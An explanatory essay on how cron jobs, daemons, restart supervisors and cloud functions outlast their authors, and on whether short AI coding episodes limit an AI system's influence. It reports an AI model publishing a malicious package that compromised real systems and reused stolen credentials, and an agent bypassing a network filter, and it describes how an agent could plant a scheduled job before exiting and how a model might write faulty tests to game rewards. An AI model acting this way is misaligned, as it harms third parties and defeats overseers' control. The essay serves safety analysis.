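# Scheduled jobs, daemons and persistent processes that keep acting after their author stops

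## How a program keeps running after its author stops

A persistent process is any program, or arrangement for starting one, that keeps acting after its author has stopped working. Much routine computing depends on such processes, including nightly backups, mail delivery, billing runs and the renewal of security certificates. They run unattended, and the person who set them up may have left years ago. They matter to AI safety because AI systems now write and install software in short, bounded tasks, and the effects of a short task may last long after it ends.

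One of the simplest persistent processes is a single line of text:

```
0 22 * * 1-5    mail -s "It's 10pm" joe%Joe,%%Where are your kids?%
```

*crontab(5)* (Vixie, 2012) gives a sample job for cron, the standard scheduler on Unix and Linux machines. The job starts with five time fields, `0 22 * * 1-5`, and the rest is a command. The fields give the minute (0 to 59), hour (0 to 23), day of the month, month and day of the week. The asterisks mean every day of the month and every month. Both 0 and 7 stand for Sunday, so 1-5 means Monday to Friday. Cron therefore runs the command at 10 p.m. every weekday, which sends Joe an email with the subject "It's 10pm" and a question about his children. Cron turns each percent sign in the command into a line break and passes everything after the first one to the mail program as the body of the message.

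A scheduled job is a stored instruction to start a program at set times. Cron checks its entries every minute and starts whatever matches the clock, under the account of the user who owns the table. The five time fields in a cron entry don't include the year, so they cannot express an expiry date, and the job keeps running on schedule. Cron normally mails any output to the table's owner, but an empty MAILTO setting at the top of the table turns this off, and the job can then run for years without anyone reading what it produces.

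Here, a program's author is the person or AI system that wrote or installed it, and its operator is whoever runs it now. After three years, the operator of Joe's reminder may be an administrator who inherited the machine and has never opened the table. An episode is one bounded stretch of an AI system's work, from receiving a task to stopping. People do not work in episodes in this sense, but whoever typed the line above was in much the same position, since they spent half a minute creating a job with no end date.

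Cron and daemons, the background programs of Unix, are both old. Vixie describes cron's present table format as close to that of V7, the Seventh Edition of Unix, which Bell Labs released in 1979. An old BSD manual page in DragonFly BSD's source archive has the same five time fields, followed by the name of the user whose permissions the command runs with. The traditional procedure for creating a daemon comes from System V, AT&T's commercial Unix, and a single library call in Berkeley's 4.4BSD carried out part of it.

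### Daemons and the end of a session

A daemon is a program that runs in the background without a user attached. Cron is a daemon, so every scheduled job on a Unix machine depends on one.

An ordinary program belongs to the session that started it. When someone logs in and opens a shell on a terminal, the commands they type run as children of that shell. When the terminal closes, the operating system sends a hangup signal to the programs still attached to it, which ends them unless they have made other arrangements. A daemon survives because it has already detached itself from the session and the terminal. *daemon(7)*, a manual page from systemd, the service manager on many Linux machines, lists the traditional steps. The program first calls fork to create a copy of itself, the child. The child calls setsid, which places it in a new session with no terminal, then forks again and exits. Because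 the remaining process no longer has a parent, it becomes a child of process number 1, which starts the rest of the system and runs until the machine shuts down. The daemon also connects its input and output to a device that discards everything, moves to the root directory so that it does not block the removal of a disk, and writes its process number to a file so that no second copy starts.

The second fork keeps the daemon from accidentally acquiring a terminal again, as the Linux man-pages project's *daemon(3)* explains. After calling setsid, the child leads its new session, and on Linux a session leader that opens a free terminal acquires it as its controlling terminal. The grandchild is not a session leader, so it cannot do this. The library call from BSD omits the second fork, and the systemd developers advise against using that call.

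Newer daemons skip the whole procedure. The author or an administrator writes a short description of the service, the unit file, and systemd starts the program in a session of its own. The author's login was never its ancestor, so there is nothing to detach from. (Some machines end a user's leftover processes at logout, but a system service is not one of them.)

A daemon doesn't have to run all the time. Systemd can start one when the machine boots, when a timer expires, when someone plugs in a device, or when the first connection arrives at a network socket. In the last case, systemd opens the socket and keeps it open, and the kernel queues incoming requests until the daemon is ready. The daemon can therefore restart without losing requests, and the service appears to users to have been running throughout.

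### Restart supervisors

A program that crashes stays stopped unless something restarts it. A restart supervisor is a program that watches another and restarts it when it stops. Systemd also does this, and the Restart= setting in the unit file determines most of its restart behaviour. According to Arch Linux's *systemd.service(5)*, the default is "no". The recommended value for long-running services is "on-failure", which restarts the program after an error code, a crash or a timeout. "Always" restarts it even when it has finished normally.

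By default, systemd waits 100 milliseconds before restarting a service. An administrator can make the delay grow with each failure. One sample configuration sets delays of 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 seconds, then stays at 160. A watchdog covers programs that hang without crashing. The service must signal systemd at set intervals, and if a signal doesn't arrive, systemd kills the process and, under most restart settings, starts a new one. It does not restart a service that an operator stopped deliberately, and it limits how often a service may start within a given period. It does not limit how long a service runs unless someone sets a limit.

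If a service is configured with `Restart=always`, systemd starts its program again after it exits, even if the code has run to its last line. The default delay is a tenth of a second. This setting is in a separate file, so someone who read only the source code would conclude that the program does its task once.

### Queue workers

A queue worker takes tasks from a list that other programs fill. Printing is a long-standing example: an application puts a file in the spool directory, the print server picks it up, and the application can close before the file is printed. Systemd can watch the directory and start the print server only when a file appears, so between jobs there may be no print server process running, only a unit file and an empty directory.

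Cloud providers sell queues as a service. A sample command in *Schedule types in EventBridge Scheduler*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business AWS, creates a schedule that puts a message in such a queue every five minutes. Another program then acts on the messages, and the schedule, the queue and that program may each have a different author.

Joe's reminder depends only on the clock, while a queue worker depends on a supply of tasks. The people or programs that add those tasks determine when it acts and what it acts on. If they stop, the worker sits idle, but a single new task can start it again, even after months.

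### Cloud functions

A cloud function is a short program that a provider's machines start at chosen times or in response to chosen events. The customer uploads the code but doesn't manage the machines. AWS's product is called Lambda, and *Lambda quotas* lists the maximum length of a single run as 15 minutes, or 90 minutes for some functions on a special class of machine. AWS intends Lambda for short tasks that keep no state between runs, so any data a later run needs must be saved in separate storage.

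A customer can schedule a function with either a cron expression or a simpler phrase such as "rate(5 minutes)". AWS's cron expressions include a year field, which accepts values up to 2199. A rate schedule starts immediately if the customer gives no start date. According to AWS's *Amazon EventBridge Scheduler*, start and end dates are optional, and the scheduler can retry a failed call up to 185 times over as long as 24 hours and store events it fails to deliver.

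A scheduler needs permission to act when the customer is not there to grant it. AWS's *Invoke a Lambda function on a schedule* describes an execution role, a standing set of permissions that lets the scheduler call the function "on your behalf". If the customer creates the schedule in the web console, AWS sets up the role automatically, and the role remains after the customer logs out.

Lambda also offers durable functions for work with long gaps. A durable function saves its progress at checkpoints, suspends itself, and later resumes where it stopped. AWS's price list includes the example of an insurance claim that requires a 30-second analysis by a language model, a wait of typically seven days for a human adjuster, and a 2-second payment step. The claim is open for a week but uses 32 seconds of computing. AWS doesn't charge for an ordinary durable function's running time during the wait,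 but it does charge for storing the checkpoints.

### What has to last

To keep acting, all of these arrangements need a trigger, a host, stored state, credentials and someone who pays.

| | Trigger | Host | Stored state | Credentials | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daemon | Boot, a connection, a device, a file or a timer | The machine and its service manager | Program, unit file, data on disk | The account the daemon runs under | Owner of the machine |
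| Scheduled job | The clock | The machine and its cron daemon | The line in the table and the program it starts | The account that owns the table | Owner of the machine |
| Queue worker | A new item in the queue | The worker's machine and the queue's | The program and the waiting items | Permission to read the queue and act on its items | Owner of the machine or cloud account |
| Cloud function | An event or a schedule | Whichever machine the provider picks | Code, schedule, data in outside storage | The execution role | Holder of the cloud account |
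| Restart supervisor | The exit, crash or silence of another program | The same machine as that program | The unit file with its restart setting | Authority to start the service under its account | Owner of the machine |

The author does not appear in the table. An author may own the machine or hold the account, but the process runs just as well if someone else does. Removing what any one column lists stops the process, so wiping the disk, revoking the role or closing the account ends it even if the other four remain in place.

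A short-lived process can leave instructions that outlast it by storing them in a file. In *Quine*, Ke (2026) builds AI agents (language models with tools and permission to act) directly as operating-system processes, and describes what such a process keeps. Its memory disappears when it exits, and in Ke's design this includes the agent's working memory and conversation history. Its environment variables, short settings such as the name of a home directory, are copied to any child processes it starts. Only files outlast it regardless of what else happens. A cron table is a file, so an agent could add a job to it just before exiting, and the job would run that night even though the agent had lost every trace of why it added it.

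The host's rules determine what happens in cases the author may not have thought about. For example, suppose a job is set for 2:30 a.m. in a place with daylight saving time. On the spring night when that time does not exist, neither cron nor AWS's scheduler runs it. In autumn, when 2:30 occurs twice, cron as Vixie describes it runs the job twice and AWS runs it once. This hardly matters for a backup, but it does for a payment. Moving a payment job from one host to the other would change how often the money goes out, even though nobody had edited the job.

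In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review of AI agents, Zhu and Cai (2026) criticize the use of "persistent" for several properties that need not occur together. Task persistence lets work pause and resume, or continue in the background. Environmental persistence means that the world stays changed, or keeps changing, while the agent is not observing it. Authority persistence, which deserves separate treatment, means that credentials or permission to act remain after the original interaction ends.

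Zhu and Cai have AI agents in mind, but the terms fit plain programs well, and applying them shows that the properties can occur separately. A file that someone edited last year and nobody has touched since has only environmental persistence, because the change remains but has no further effect unless a person or program reads the file. The insurance claim has task persistence, since the function resumes partway through a job it began a week earlier. Joe's reminder has no task persistence, because every run starts from nothing and finishes completely. It does have authority to send mail from somebody's account, and that authority is renewed by default every weekday at ten.

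They argue that durable permissions carry a different kind of risk from durable memory. When an agent runs on a schedule and can repeatedly change live systems, policies may change, its assumptions may expire, and its actions may begin to affect people who were not there at the start. They want such permissions to have explicit conditions for renewal, ways of revoking them, budget limits and audit records. Their argument rests on how permissions work, since their review aims to clarify concepts and does not estimate how often standing permissions lead to trouble. They also note that the public evidence on AI agents is much stronger for bounded episodes than for obligations that run over weeks or months. Still, the reasoning seems right, and it applies more strongly to a simple script than to an agent, because an agent might notice that a policy has changed, while a script with no check for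 the change will keep running with the same permissions.

### Two seconds every five minutes

Suppose an author installs a cloud function that runs for 2 seconds every 5 minutes. In cron the time fields would be `*/5 * * * *`, where the slash means "every fifth"; on AWS it is "rate(5 minutes)", and setting up the schedule takes one command. The function runs 12 times an hour, which over 365 days makes

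12 × 24 × 365 = 105,120 runs,

and at 2 seconds each these come to 210,240 seconds, or 58.4 hours of computing. For more than 99 per cent of the year the function is not running at all. No run is longer than 2 seconds.

A program that computed for 58.4 hours without a break would finish on the third day. The function spreads the same amount of computing over twelve months, and at the end of them it is still never more than about five minutes from its next action. Over ten years it would run more than a million times, still taking 2 seconds each time. The length of each run depends on the code and the provider's time limit, while how long the arrangement lasts depends on the five conditions in the table.

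A cap on the length of each run does not stop this function either. It finishes within 3 seconds, which AWS's *Configure Lambda function timeout* gives as the default and which is the strictest setting most customers will encounter. Lowering the cap from 15 minutes to 3 seconds would stop many other programs but not this one.

The remaining condition is that someone pays for the function, which costs little or nothing to run. AWS charges for Lambda by the request and by the gigabyte-second, meaning one second of running time with one gigabyte of memory. With one gigabyte, the function uses about 8,760 requests and 17,520 gigabyte-seconds in an average month. The free monthly allowance, which AWS presents as always free, is one million requests and 400,000 gigabyte-seconds, enough for 22 such functions. Even at the full rate for AWS's Virginia region, the function would cost about $3.50 a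 year, leaving aside any charge for the scheduler. In an account that uses little else, it may never add a charge to the bill that would prompt anyone to ask what it is for.

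## Influence, control and intent once the author is gone

A person who writes a program may still be connected to what it does after they stop working on it. The author has influence if the program's effects trace back to their work, and control if they could still change or stop it. The program follows their intent if it does what they meant it to do. These usually go together while the author is working on the program, so everyday speech seldom separates them. After the author stops, each can end at a different time, and influence may outlast the other two by years.

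Someone sets an alarm for six and goes to sleep. While asleep they have no control over the clock, but it rings at six as they intended, and once awake they can turn it off. Now suppose they leave for the airport at four and forget about the alarm. It rings in an empty bedroom and wakes a neighbour. The traveller still caused the noise, but did not mean to wake the neighbour and cannot turn the alarm off from the airport.

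A standing order is an instruction to a bank to pay a fixed sum at set intervals. A woman sets one up to give a charity £20 a month and dies some years later. The payments continue until someone tells the bank she has died. She still has influence, but control has passed to the bank and to whoever settles her estate. Her intent is harder to judge, because the instruction contains only an amount, a date and a payee. She may have wanted the charity to have the money for as long as there was any, or she may have meant to give only while she was earning.

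Joe's reminder about his children can become pointless while he still has full control of it. Fifteen years later, the children have left home, but cron still runs exactly what Joe typed, even though he could delete the line in seconds. A job that empties a folder can go wrong in the same way and do much more harm. Suppose its author sets it to delete files more than 30 days old, which is sensible while the folder holds temporary files. Later, another team starts keeping signed contracts there. The job deletes them a month after they arrive and logs every run as a success, because the job's file contains the author's instruction but not its purpose.

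Control is also a matter of degree. Joe can delete his line only if he remembers it exists, and a former employee may remember a job but no longer have a password. A program's permission to act is separate from its author's control, so the program can keep its access after the author has lost theirs. An author can plan for this by writing code that acts only once they have left.

### When the act takes place

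If we say that an author has "stopped", we assume that their act ended when their work did. Philosophers have debated such assumptions for more than fifty years, mostly using killings as examples.

In *Agency* (1971), Donald Davidson argues that "we never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature." He considers a queen who kills a king by pouring poison into his ear, and argues that she has finished killing him once she has poured it. If the killing were a further act, caused by the movement of her hand, she would have caused herself to kill the king and would still have something to do after pouring. But the pouring was enough to cause his death. Davidson also rejects the view that the killing is one long event that begins with the pouring and ends with the death. In moving her hand, the queen did something that caused the king to die, and doing something that causes a person's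 death is killing them, so the killing took no longer than the movement. Davidson thinks people resist this because they confuse a description with the event it describes. The word "killing" refers to a death, but the death is not part of what the queen did.

A person's deeds can still include the consequences of their movements. Davidson takes up what the philosopher Joel Feinberg called the accordion effect. A man moves his finger, which flicks a switch, lights a room and alerts a prowler. He has done all of these things, although he made only one movement and may have known nothing about the prowler. We can describe his act in terms of more and more of its consequences without making the act itself any longer.

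On this view, whoever typed Joe's reminder acted for half a minute. We can describe what they did as typing a line, scheduling a job, or sending Joe about 260 emails a year, and the last description is just as accurate after the author has gone home. The author stops acting when they leave the keyboard, but that doesn't limit what they did, because a description of the act can include all of its later effects.

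In the version discussed in *Events, Processes, and the Time of a Killing* (Levy, 2020), the king dies in hospital three days after the queen poisons him, which makes the killing hard to date. If the killing was the pouring of the poison, she killed him three days before he died. Levy contrasts this with an answer drawn from Judith Jarvis Thomson's *The Time of a Killing* (1971), on which the killing lasts from the pouring to the death. That avoids a killing that is over while its victim is still alive, but it has the awkward implication that, if the queen dies an hour after pouring the poison, she is still killing the king for almost three days after her own death.

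Thomson may have been more guarded than this. Bennett (1973), in *Shooting, Killing, and Dying*, reports her as holding that there is no short, fully satisfactory answer to precisely when one person killed another. Sandis (2006), in *When Did the Killing Occur?*, reaches a similar conclusion. He rejects both the early date and the moment of death, and argues that we can place a killing in time, though less precisely than a shooting.

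If an act lasts until its effects arrive, the author of a running job has not stopped acting. They are still emailing Joe, whatever else they are doing this evening, and the woman with the standing order goes on giving to charity after she dies. People sometimes talk this way about wills and bequests, but few would say that she did something last Tuesday if she was already dead.

Bennett's own solution avoids both difficulties. In his example, one man shoots another in a duel at dawn, and the victim dies at dusk. The shooting was a single action that happened at dawn and became a killing at dusk. Bennett points out that events often gain properties after they are over. In 1813 a woman gave birth to the composer of *Parsifal*, but nobody could describe the birth that way until the opera existed, around 1880. He also cites legal practice. Prosecutors who have charged a man with assault change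 the charge to homicide if the victim dies, although the man has done nothing more.

This fits the folder job well. Installing it was routine housekeeping at the time, and it became the destruction of a contract some years later, when the author may have been working elsewhere. On Bennett's account, the author has stopped, but what they did is not yet settled. He adds that people are readier to say that a killing is already happening when the death is close and certain. People tend to speak the same way when a scheduler is reliable, so someone who has scheduled a payment for tomorrow will often say that the bill is paid.

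Levy distinguishes an act from the larger process it belongs to. A cook who mixes the batter and puts the cake in the oven has finished acting, but the baking continues for another forty minutes. Likewise, the queen is acting during only the first phase of the killing of the king. Levy gives some signs that this phase is over: the queen can no longer control what is happening, she is making no effort, and it no longer makes sense to ask her why she is doing it.

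These signs all appear together with poison, at least if there is no antidote, but not with a scheduled job. Joe makes no effort at ten o'clock, yet he could still delete the line before then, and it makes sense to ask him why he lets it run. He has finished typing, but he remains answerable for leaving the job in place in a way that the dead woman is not. This is a good reason to treat control separately from whether the author is still acting.

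These philosophers agree on when the queen poured the poison and when the king died, but disagree about which stretch of time to call the killing. So none of their accounts supports inferring that an author's influence is brief because the author acts only briefly. On Davidson's, Bennett's and Levy's accounts, the author does act only briefly, but it doesn't follow that the influence is brief. On the account that Levy draws from Thomson, the author is still acting for as long as the program is producing the effects in question.

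### A program that nobody could alter

A bank can cancel a dead customer's payments, but nobody had that power over the code at the centre of the Tornado Cash case. Tornado Cash is a cryptocurrency mixer, which pools deposits from many users so that outsiders cannot easily match a withdrawal to a deposit. It relies on smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that run automatically when set conditions are met. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* (2025) explains the distinction that decided the case, between mutable contracts, which their operators can update or disconnect, and immutable ones, which nobody can alter.

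An immutable contract also lacks most of the weak points of an ordinary scheduled job. Wiping one disk does not remove it, because many computers hold copies of the blockchain. The user who sends a transaction triggers the contract and normally pays the network's fee, so the authors don't need to keep an account open or even remember that the contract exists.

The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, saying it helped criminals, including North Korea, launder money. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, the plaintiffs argued that the Treasury had exceeded its powers under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 statute that lets it block certain "property". The district court sided with the Treasury. According to the law firm BCLP's summary, *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash*, the court found that the organisation running Tornado Cash had an interest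 in the smart contracts because they earned it revenue.

The Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit reversed that decision on 26 November 2024. *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Sanction of Tornado Cash Crypto Code* (2024), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, explains that the court did so mainly because immutable contracts are not property, since nobody can own them or exclude others from using them. *What is “property”?* (2024), a post on 600 Camp, a blog about the Fifth Circuit, adds that the contracts are beyond the ownership or control of anyone, "including their creators".

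This is a very clear case of influence without control. The contracts exist because particular people wrote them, but those people cannot switch them off any more than a stranger can. The two courts' disagreement also shows that someone can profit from a program without controlling it, since the revenue the district court relied on did not depend on anyone being able to change the code. Sanctions could discourage people from using the contracts, but the code stayed the same both when the Treasury imposed them and when it took Tornado Cash off its sanctions list in March 2025.

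The ruling is limited evidence about authors' responsibility. The judges were deciding what "property" means in one statute, and finding that nobody owns a program doesn't settle whether its authors are responsible for writing it. Other people's choices also come between the authors and each use of the mixer. Davidson describes a similar case in a footnote, in which Jones deliberately gets Smith to shoot Clifford. We would not say that Jones shot Clifford, and we might or might not say that Jones killed him. If a thief launders money through Tornado Cash, the authors' work and the thief's decision are both among the causes. Joe's reminder sends emails without any such decision, so they trace back to its author more directly.

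### A program that acted where its author did not aim

A program can also reach people its author never had in mind. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published by the AI company Anthropic on 30 July 2026, describes an exercise in which the company's model Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company's systems. According to its instructions, the model was in a simulation with no internet access, but it had real access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing firm. The model wrote a malicious software package and published it in a public registry, expecting the fictional company's machines to install it.

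The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to scan them for malware. When the model published the package, it did not know this company existed. The hidden code sent back the company's credentials, and the model used them to get further into the company's systems. These details come from Anthropic's review of its own records. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* relies on the same disclosure. When it published the disclosure, Anthropic was discussing an outside review with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems.

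Under Davidson's test for agency, a person is the agent of an event if what they did was intentional under at least one description. A naval officer who sinks the *Bismarck*, believing it to be the *Tirpitz*, is the agent of the sinking even though he did not mean to sink that ship. It is an open question whether a language model has intentions in Davidson's sense, but the model was plainly trying to get its package installed. By the same standard, it was the agent of the attack on the security company, even though it had aimed at a company that did not exist.

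The outcome was only partly an accident. The model did not choose where the package would run, but it had considered the possibility of real victims and wrongly dismissed it. Early in the run, it wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet were real. It then persuaded itself that everything around it was staged, and when automated scanners began installing the package, it took them for scripted parts of the exercise. Its later use of the stolen credentials was deliberate, though it rested on the same mistake.

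The model was still running throughout the incident, so the package had not outlived its author, although it ran on a system its author had not targeted. The registry's security systems removed the package. If the model's run had ended just after publication, the package could still have executed on the scanner and sent out the credentials, but the model could not have used them.

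## The argument that short coding tasks confine an AI system

The malicious package that Mythos 5 published did its damage while the model was still running. Most coding tasks end more quietly: the system receives a request, edits some files, runs the tests and stops. One line of thought in AI safety treats that brevity as a protection. If a system works only in short tasks, and people score the results straight away, it has no occasion to pursue anything long-term, so its influence on the world should be short as well. This is the confinement argument, and it has four premises:

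- P1: The system works in short episodes, and training scores it only on results that arrive within a short feedback window.
- P2: The system therefore comes to aim at nothing beyond the episode.
- P3: Reviewers can judge its code on its merits when the system delivers it.
- P4: When the system stops, its steering of the world stops.

The conclusion is that the system influences the world only for short spans of time, and only through code that reviewers accepted.

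The feedback window is the period whose results developers use to score or train an AI system. Suppose a company asks a coding system to repair an invoice program that fails on 29 February, and the system works for 20 minutes. Its developer trained it on thousands of similar repairs and scored each one by whether the program passed its tests a minute later (P1). No score depended on what happened in March, so training gave the system no reason to develop goals about March (P2). A programmer reads the 40 changed lines and accepts them (P3). The system then stops and no longer acts on the invoices, the company or anything else (P4).

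P1 is about how people build and train the system, and anyone with the training records could check it. P2 is a prediction about what such training produces. P3 is about the code and its readers, and would give some protection even against a system with bad aims. P4 is about the world after the system has gone. This version of the argument is a reconstruction from several writers, some of whom would accept only part of it.

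### Software as short-term work

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman (2022) make a detailed case for much of P1, P2 and P3. They respond to the fear that AI systems with their own goals will overpower humanity. They argue that this could happen only if a powerful AI system with long-term goals exists and, in several key fields, only systems with long-term goals are powerful. They grant for the sake of argument that such a system could exist, but doubt that it would face no other powerful systems. People would have the help of short-term AI systems, which Barak and Edelman expect to supply the vast majority of AI's power.

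They sort human occupations the same way. Software developers, architects, engineers and artists have short-term goals, because other people can evaluate their work on its own merits. Heads of companies and countries have long-term goals, because nobody can confidently assess a strategy until someone has carried it out.

For Barak and Edelman, an agent has a goal if the simplest explanation of its past actions is that it was trying to reach that goal. A goal is long-term if it needs planning on the scale of taking over the world, over long periods and among many other agents. By this standard, writing software to a specification and designing a bridge are both short-term goals. This holds even though a bridge may stand for a century, because "short-term" describes how much planning the work needs and how soon people can assess it. Barak and Edelman note in a footnote that engineers can test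 a bridge's stability before anyone builds it. They accept that an AI system trained on such tests might exploit flaws in them, but think that known techniques can probably prevent this.

A commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay objected that software engineers do plan far ahead when they choose a program's architecture, and that this can separate a great engineer from a good one. The objection has some force, since much of an architecture's value comes from making it easier to add changes that nobody has requested yet. It applies less to repairing an invoice program.

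Barak and Edelman also give a reason for developers to keep feedback windows short. In reinforcement learning, developers train a system by rewarding the results of its actions. Suppose the reward arrives only after H steps, and each step has an independent probability p of a mistake that ruins the attempt. The chance of reaching the reward is then

(1 − p)^H,

which shrinks exponentially as H grows. If p is 1 per cent, about 37 attempts in 100 survive 100 steps, but only about 1 in 23,000 survives 1,000 steps. A developer who waits that long for a result has very little to train on.

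The example for P2 is a coding system whose developers train it to pass given tests and reward it for each task separately. Once in use, the system also writes the tests for its own later work. It could write a faulty test, losing some reward on the present task but making later rewards easy to collect for a long time. If, to use invented numbers, honest work earns 0.8 per task, it earns 8.8 over eleven tasks. Writing the faulty test earns 0 on the first task and 1 on each of the next ten, for a total of 10. A system that maximised its total reward would write the faulty test, but one that maximised its reward on each task separately would not, because 0 is less than 0.8.

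Barak and Edelman expect ordinary training to produce a system that treats each task separately. Their example is GPT-3, a language model trained to predict the next word. A model optimized for its total score might make a few bad predictions at the start to steer toward text that repeats "blah" endlessly, because such text soon becomes very easy to predict, but GPT-3 does not do this.

They conclude that short-term systems "cannot by design have any long-term goals", but acknowledge in a footnote that training in short episodes could, for subtle reasons, produce such goals by accident. They think this is easier to avoid than it is to align a system that is meant to care about the long term. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that developers may lengthen the feedback window once they catch systems tampering with short-term results, which would weaken the support for P2.

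### Plans that pay off too late

Glass (2022), in *Generative, Episodic Objectives for Safe AI*, also relies on short-term training, but he puts more weight on when a hostile plan would produce its benefits. He argues that two features of the AI models of the time would keep them safe even at superhuman intelligence. Their generative objective rewards producing text like the text they learned from, and their episodic objective excludes performance after the current episode.

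Glass imagines a very capable model writing code for a new AI feature. The model understands that hiding code to spread itself over the internet would help it produce better text in the future, and that a worm aimed at the control systems for pesticides would increase the number of insects. Glass expects both facts to have almost no effect on what the model writes. He admits that such indifference would look very strange in a human, because people who care about doing a job well usually also care about doing it well in the future.

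For episodes of less than about ten hours of human work, Glass sees no realistic way for a system with human-level ability to carry out a serious hostile act and benefit from it before the episode ends. He doesn't deny that a system could start something harmful within an hour, and one of his own examples of a dangerous output is a source file with a hidden exploit.

Glass treats the generative objective as a protection in its own right, partly because nobody executes the model's text during training, so a hostile program could never improve a score. This part of the argument is weaker now that it is standard to train coding systems by running what they write. A test environment executes the program, and the score depends on the result. Some training also gives the system tools that can reach the outside world. In September 2026 an agent in an OpenAI training run bypassed a network filter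 and queried an outside chatbot, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

Glass considered the objection that someone would drop the safe objectives to get more capable systems, but he thought this unlikely because the generative objective lets developers learn from huge amounts of cheap text. Developers did keep that objective, but they added reinforcement learning to it. Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher at Berkeley, described the chatbots of the time as a hybrid on the Center for AI Policy's podcast. He thought their strength came from imitating human text and that the reinforcement learning on top was still rather poor.

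The episodic objective does not depend on leaving code unexecuted, so Glass's argument from payoffs still applies after this change. But he presented the two objectives as layers, each of which would protect people if the other failed. A coding system whose score depends on running its code has only the episodic layer.

### Bounded services and planning horizons

The idea that AI work comes in bounded pieces is older than both essays. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a future in which people use highly capable AI as a range of services instead of building one agent with its own goals. A typical service delivers "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". Seizing resources or resisting shutdown would hinder such work. A translation system, for example, may contain a great deal of knowledge about the world but do nothing except translate text.

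Drexler distinguishes providing a service from developing the system that provides it, and he describes both tasks as bounded in scope and duration. Suppose an AI system spends an afternoon developing a translation service. The development and each translation are bounded tasks, but the service may run for ten years. Drexler's model does not rule this out, and he lists monitoring and upgrading services as further bounded tasks. A service can therefore run for years while consisting entirely of short tasks, like the cloud function that runs for two seconds every five minutes. Drexler also observes that the best way for software to avoid being scrapped is to be useful. This means a service can survive for years even if no part of it aims to survive.

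In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues propose a law based on how far ahead a system plans. It would cover long-term planning agents, which are algorithms designed to produce plans and to prefer those they expect to better serve a given goal over a long time horizon. Such an agent has an incentive to deceive people and escape their control, and Cohen and his colleagues doubt that tests would reveal this if the agent were capable enough. They would forbid developers to build such agents above a certain level of capability and would strictly control the resources needed to build them. Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that some long-term planning agents could in theory be harmless or even magnificent, but that nobody yet knows how to make one that is both safe and able to thwart human control.

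A rule like this would presumably not cover a system designed only for short coding tasks. *Position* (2025), which cites Cohen's work, instead proposes regulating AI agents based on the sequences of actions they take autonomously. Either approach could miss an agent that adds one line to a cron table and exits, because this takes very few actions and no long-range planning.

Cohen has also proposed a design that would make P2 much easier to believe. In his Boxed Myopic AI, an agent talks to one person in a sealed room. The person leaves by pressing a button, which ends the episode before the door opens. The agent's reward depends only on the current episode, so its words can't affect that reward once they reach the outside world. Cohen thinks the agent might understand how its advice would change the whole universe and still not care.

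The sealed room limits what the agent has reason to aim at, but not the effects of its advice, which the person may act on for decades after leaving. Cohen concedes that the delay would make the agent inconvenient for some uses, since it could not interact with the economy at high speed. Many coding systems are not sealed off in this way. They download packages, call other services and sometimes deploy their code, so a change they make outside can affect their results before the episode ends.

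### Four spans of time

These writers all discuss time horizons, but they measure different things. In Barak and Edelman's formula, the horizon is the number of steps before the reward. They also use the term for how far ahead predicted events lie, when they argue that intelligence, like a sophisticated weather model, gives less advantage over longer horizons. Glass counts the hours of work in an episode. Cohen and colleagues are concerned with how far off a plan's goal is.

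The confinement argument involves the feedback window and three other time spans. Running time is how long the AI system itself computes and acts in an episode. The goal horizon is how far in the future its intended outcomes lie. Effect duration is how long what it made keeps changing the world.

Suppose an AI system writes a letter asking a landlord to repair a boiler, designs a road bridge, runs a one-off script that deletes files more than 30 days old from a folder, and sets up a nightly job that does the same. The figures below are invented.

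| | Running time | Feedback window | Goal horizon | Effect duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 1 minute | 5 minutes, until the user accepts the draft | 5 minutes if it aims at acceptance, 3 weeks if it aims at the repair | Some weeks, through the landlord's decisions |
| Bridge | 6 hours | 1 day of simulated loads | 1 day if it aims at passing, 100 years if it aims at a sound bridge | 100 years |
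| One-off script | 3 minutes | 4 minutes, until the result passes a check | 4 minutes if it aims at passing, longer if it aims at free disk space | Seconds of deleting, after which the files stay gone |
| Nightly job | 3 minutes | 4 minutes, until a trial run passes a check | 4 minutes if it aims at passing, years if it aims at a tidy folder | Until someone removes the job |

Anyone can time a run, and the developer knows which results it scored. The effects are also visible, though it may take years to see how long they last. The goal horizon is harder to establish. Each row has two values for it because the same letter, design or script could come from a system that aims only at approval or from one that aims at the work's purpose. P2 amounts to the claim that the smaller value is correct.

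The one-off script and the nightly job have the same running time and feedback window, and they can use identical code to delete the files. The only difference is a cron entry that repeats the deletion every night until somebody stops it. Neither a cap on running time nor a rule that developers must score results within five minutes would distinguish the two.

The feedback window can also be longer than the run. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) uses the term "incentivized episode" for roughly the period over which training pushes the system to perform well. Suppose a developer scored the nightly job by whether the customer was still using it a month later. The job would still run for three minutes, but the feedback window would be a month, and by the reasoning behind P2 the system might learn to aim for results a month ahead.

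METR's "time horizon", a widely used measure of AI progress, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on METR's estimates of how long tasks take skilled people. It is different from all four of these spans. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR gave 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. By May 2026, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it gave 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers its measurements beyond 16 hours unreliable.

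Those hours measure how long the tasks take humans. A model may finish a 16-hour task much faster, and METR's figure does not depend on the model's goal or how long its output lasts. If a skilled administrator needs three minutes to schedule the nightly job, that task was already within GPT-4's time horizon.

### Three conclusions that the argument could have

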